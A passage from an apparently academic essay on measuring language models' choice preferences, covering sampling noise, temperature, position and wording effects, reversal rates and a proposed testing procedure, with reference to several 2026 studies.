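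A training experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports this reply but also limits it. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same utility function, with one unit of utility worth 1, 2 or 4 units on the logit scale. The fitted precisions were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99, so the method does measure a real property of the model. But a developer can evidently set that property. At temperature 1, the three copies would choose an option that was one unit better 73, 88 and 98 per cent of the time, although they were trained to have the same preferences.

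The reply fails when the model reasons before it answers, because no single logit gap describes the choice. A gap measured without reasoning is also a poor guide to the model's choices with reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning first, the bias towards the first position grew in three and reversed in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, being listed first had the same effect as about 4.5 extra percentage points of return. With reasoning, the effect rose to about 14 points.

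Reasoning does not always make choices less coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the details of forced choices step by step and found less incoherence in models that had time to reason. They also concluded that earlier research had probably overstated how coherent models' values are.

We can still estimate a reasoning model's choice probabilities by repeating each question. Those probabilities describe the model together with its settings, which is enough to predict how it will behave under the same settings.

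### Scores for labels and values of options

A logit measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how good an option is. The letter A might score higher than B because it more often follows the words "I choose Option" in the training data. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the probability of a first token as a preference is an assumption.

We can test whether the logit gap depends on the options or on their labels. If the same two options produced the same gap under different labels, orders and wordings, we could reasonably interpret the gap as a difference in utility. It would still be a score for text, but it would depend on the options in the way a utility does.

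Buchanan and Foster replaced the labels A and B with randomly chosen tokens and found no meaningful difference. The order of the options had more effect, but mainly in close choices. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14 per cent of those that required a trade-off, and 42 per cent of those in which the portfolios had about the same fitted utility. A utility function with a modest bonus for one position would produce this pattern.

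Order mattered more in the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied. Reversing the order changed the ranking of moral principles, or the cycles in it, in 26 of their 30 combinations of a language model and a set of examples. That count somewhat overstates the effect, because a ranking of seven principles changes if even one pair switches places.

Changes of wording can alter the utility function itself. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion from three versions of the same portfolio question. The table uses their estimates to show how many percentage points of return each model in effect deducts for risk from a portfolio with an average return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent.

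| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.15 | 5.8 |

The utility interpretation passes this test for Gemma but fails it for Llama, even though the fitted utilities explained 89 per cent of the variation in Llama's logit gaps under both the original wording and the compact table. A noise model can therefore fit one version of a question very well and still tell us little about another version.

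### Moral verdicts and the form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the question's form on a larger scale. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They then changed how they told the story or how they asked for the verdict.

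| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits to irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| Added remarks, such as that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No verdict requested, only a free response | 55.0% |

They regard the 7.5 per cent for small edits as noise, because three runs of an unchanged prompt disagreed on 8.3 per cent of the conflicts. But three answers have more chances to disagree than two. If each conflict has at most two plausible verdicts, a new answer to an unchanged prompt would differ from the majority of three earlier ones only about 3 to 6 per cent of the time. So even small edits probably had a slight effect beyond noise.

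They also conclude that how the question is asked matters more than how the story is told, but the figures do not clearly support this. They tested ways of asking on a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the hardest to change, so the smaller sample probably exaggerates the effect of how the question is asked.

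The 55 per cent also includes some measurement error, since another language model sorted the free responses into verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same job agreed only 66 per cent of the time. But the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent, which is probably too large a drop for sorting errors to explain.

One of their results suggests that sampling noise carries information. Conflicts that produced more varied answers to an unchanged prompt were also more likely to produce a new verdict when the story changed. We would expect this if noise were greatest where the language model was close to indifferent, as in a Fechner model.

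*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) found more stability. The researchers asked nine open-weight models to write out the probability that a described traveller would choose each of 300 airports. They also tested choices of restaurants and products. The most likely options settled after a few repetitions and remained stable when the researchers changed the temperature, wording or order. Changing the model had more effect than changing the prompt. These results are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were forecasting someone else's choices rather than making their own.

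### Passing moods

In a random preference model, a person's choices vary because the person is more cautious on some occasions than on others. A language model given a fresh query retains nothing from the previous one. If it answers directly, its choices vary almost entirely because of the software's random draw.

The usual reply is that a noise model can be useful even if it doesn't describe a psychological process. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several preference orderings to each language model's choices. They write that the choices can be explained "as if" preference orderings had generated them, and they make no claim about the mechanism. On this reading, a mixture should be judged by whether it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to, and theirs often predicted these better than a single scale did.

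That reply justifies using a mixture to forecast choices, but it doesn't justify treating each ordering as a set of values inside the model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the individual orderings. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1's moral choices is therefore less certain than its narrow statistical interval suggests.

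The "as if" reading also does not guarantee that a set of answers is coherent. If a user asks about several pairs in separate conversations, each answer effectively comes from a newly drawn ordering, so the answers can form a cycle even if every ordering is transitive. A person who stayed in one mood throughout would answer from a single ordering and so would never produce a cycle.

Something like a mood could still persist within one conversation, because earlier answers and reasoning remain in the text that the language model processes. Experimenters could check whether answers agree more often within one conversation than across separate ones. If they do, a random preference model would describe something more than the pooled frequencies, though the language model might simply be repeating its earlier answers.

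### A preference that is mostly position

A noise model can treat a position effect as noise. Suppose a language model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time when x comes first, but only 20 per cent when x comes second. Across equal numbers of both orders, it chooses the first option 85 per cent of the time. An experimenter who pools the orders will see only that it chooses x 55 per cent of the time, which looks like a weak preference with a lot of noise.

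If position adds a constant to the log-odds, we can separate the two effects. The odds of choosing x are 9 to 1 in one order and 1 to 4 in the other. Their geometric mean gives the odds without position:

√(9 × ¼) = 1.5

The preference for x multiplies its odds by 1.5, which is equivalent to choosing x 60 per cent of the time. Being listed first has a much larger effect, multiplying an option's odds by 6.

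The reversal rate is also misleading. A chooser who took x 55 per cent of the time on every occasion would reverse on 49.5 per cent of repeated questions. This model reverses on only 25 per cent when the prompt stays the same, averaged over the two orders. The formula from the first section gives the same result, with prompts in place of people. The choice probability has a variance V of 0.1225 between the two orders, so

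reversal rate = 2(0.55)(0.45) − 2(0.1225) = 0.25

Lowering the temperature makes the pooled figure even less informative.

| Temperature | x listed first | x listed second | Pooled | Position removed | Reversals of unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 6% | 52% | 69% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.4% | 50% | 84% | 0.4% |

As the answers become more consistent, the pooled share moves towards one half, as if the model were becoming indifferent. The corrected share moves away from one half, as it should when noise falls and preferences stay the same.

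Experimenters should make this correction separately for each pair, because the position effect may differ between pairs. Buchanan and Foster found that Qwen 3 8B was biased on average towards the first option in one selection of portfolio pairs and towards the second in another.

### Testing within one role

Some changes in a model's answers are reasonable. A model asked to shop as a pastry chef should buy different things from one asked to shop for a toddler. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role.

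Andrews builds these tests on representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective could explain them. In one test, which uses budgets, suppose a model has $12 to spend. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 5 pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys 5 apples and 2 pears. The model therefore chose each basket over the other when the other was $3 cheaper, and no utility function that increases with both goods can explain that.

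The size of the violation depends on how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here they would have to fall to $9, or 75 per cent of the original, so the penalty is 0.25. Andrews proposes similar tests for stated probabilities and for choices under uncertainty.

If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational in the sense of that theorem. Andrews also argues that contradictions caused by paraphrasing a question "count" as violations. That seems right when the paraphrase preserves the facts and the asker's role. It is less clear for some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's changes, since a model might reasonably speak more gently to the person who behaved badly than to a third party.

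The budget test has no noise model, so a single unlucky draw can produce a violation. Anyone who applies it to sampled answers needs to know how many violations sampling alone would cause.

### A procedure

The following steps separate sampling noise from the effects of position and wording before anyone fits a noise model.

1. Choose one role and keep it for the whole batch. Record the temperature, any truncation of unlikely tokens, and whether the model reasons first.
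2. Read the logits if they are available and the model answers directly. Otherwise, send each prompt many times without changing it. With only ten answers, the measured share can easily be wrong by 15 percentage points.
3. Swap the order of the options, and swap the labels separately. If A always comes first, a bias towards the letter looks the same as a bias towards the position.
4. Reword each question without changing the facts or the role.
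5. Repeat the questions at two or more temperatures to check that the service applies the setting. If the model reasons first, check whether its majority choice changes too.
6. Fit trembles, Fechner noise and random preferences to the same answers, allowing for position in each. Then use them to predict answers to new pairs and new wordings. Include pairs with a dominated option.
7. Report the differences that remain after averaging over repetitions, and which changes to the prompt caused them.

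Predicting choices under new wordings matters as much as predicting choices between new pairs of options. A utility scale that predicts choices only under the wording used to estimate it describes only the model's response to that prompt.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, have a useful way to express what remains. They asked six models about a described person's preferences between flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Another asked how much the price of one item would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. They divide each numerical answer into three parts:

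answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility + persistent discrepancy + sampling error

Suppose a model's average estimates are that a traveller would pay $420 for one flight and $350 for another. If both flights have the same listed price, the first should have to rise by $70 before the traveller is indifferent between them. If the model's average answer when asked for that increase is $40, there is a gap of $30. Repeating the questions shrinks the sampling error but leaves the gap. Ford and colleagues found large gaps of this kind, especially between the two types of question. People may be no more consistent, since their choices and valuations often disagree too.

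A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model to argue about moral questions reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the trained model still had an inconsistency that the order test would not have detected. When given each side's account of the same conflict in turn, it sided with the narrator both times in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training.

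### Comparisons with people and between models

Reversal rates from people and language models are not directly comparable, and a match between them is not evidence that the model chooses like a person, because an experimenter can set the temperature to produce one. The 31.6 per cent reversal rate in Camerer's questionnaire corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4 in favour of the preferred option. A language model with a logit gap of 1 would match that rate at a temperature of 0.71, and one with a gap of 2 would match it at 1.42.

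Repeating a question also differs between people and language models. People may remember their first answer, which a model in a fresh conversation cannot do. A human reversal rate also usually averages over people with different tastes.

Comparing quantities that do not depend on the overall amount of noise is more informative. One is the sum of money at which a chooser picks a gamble over it half the time, which Loomes and Pogrebna measured in people. Temperature does not change that sum for a model that answers directly, once the experimenter has corrected for position. Another useful comparison is whether the reversal rate falls as the difference in value between the options grows, though temperature still affects how steeply it falls.

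Two language models can differ in how noisy their choices are even at the same temperature. Given the precisions that Buchanan and Foster estimated, Gemma 4 31B would look far more decisive than Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 even if both models ranked every portfolio identically. That difference matters when choosing which model to use at that setting, but it does not mean that the models have different preferences.

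To compare preferences, researchers should give both models the same role, options and wordings, let either both or neither reason, and correct for the position of the options. They should then compare rankings, points of indifference or risk aversion, which do not depend on the scale of the logits. Even then, they need to test several wordings. With the original portfolio question, Llama 3.1 8B appears about twice as risk-averse as Gemma 4 31B, but with the compact table Llama appears almost indifferent to risk.
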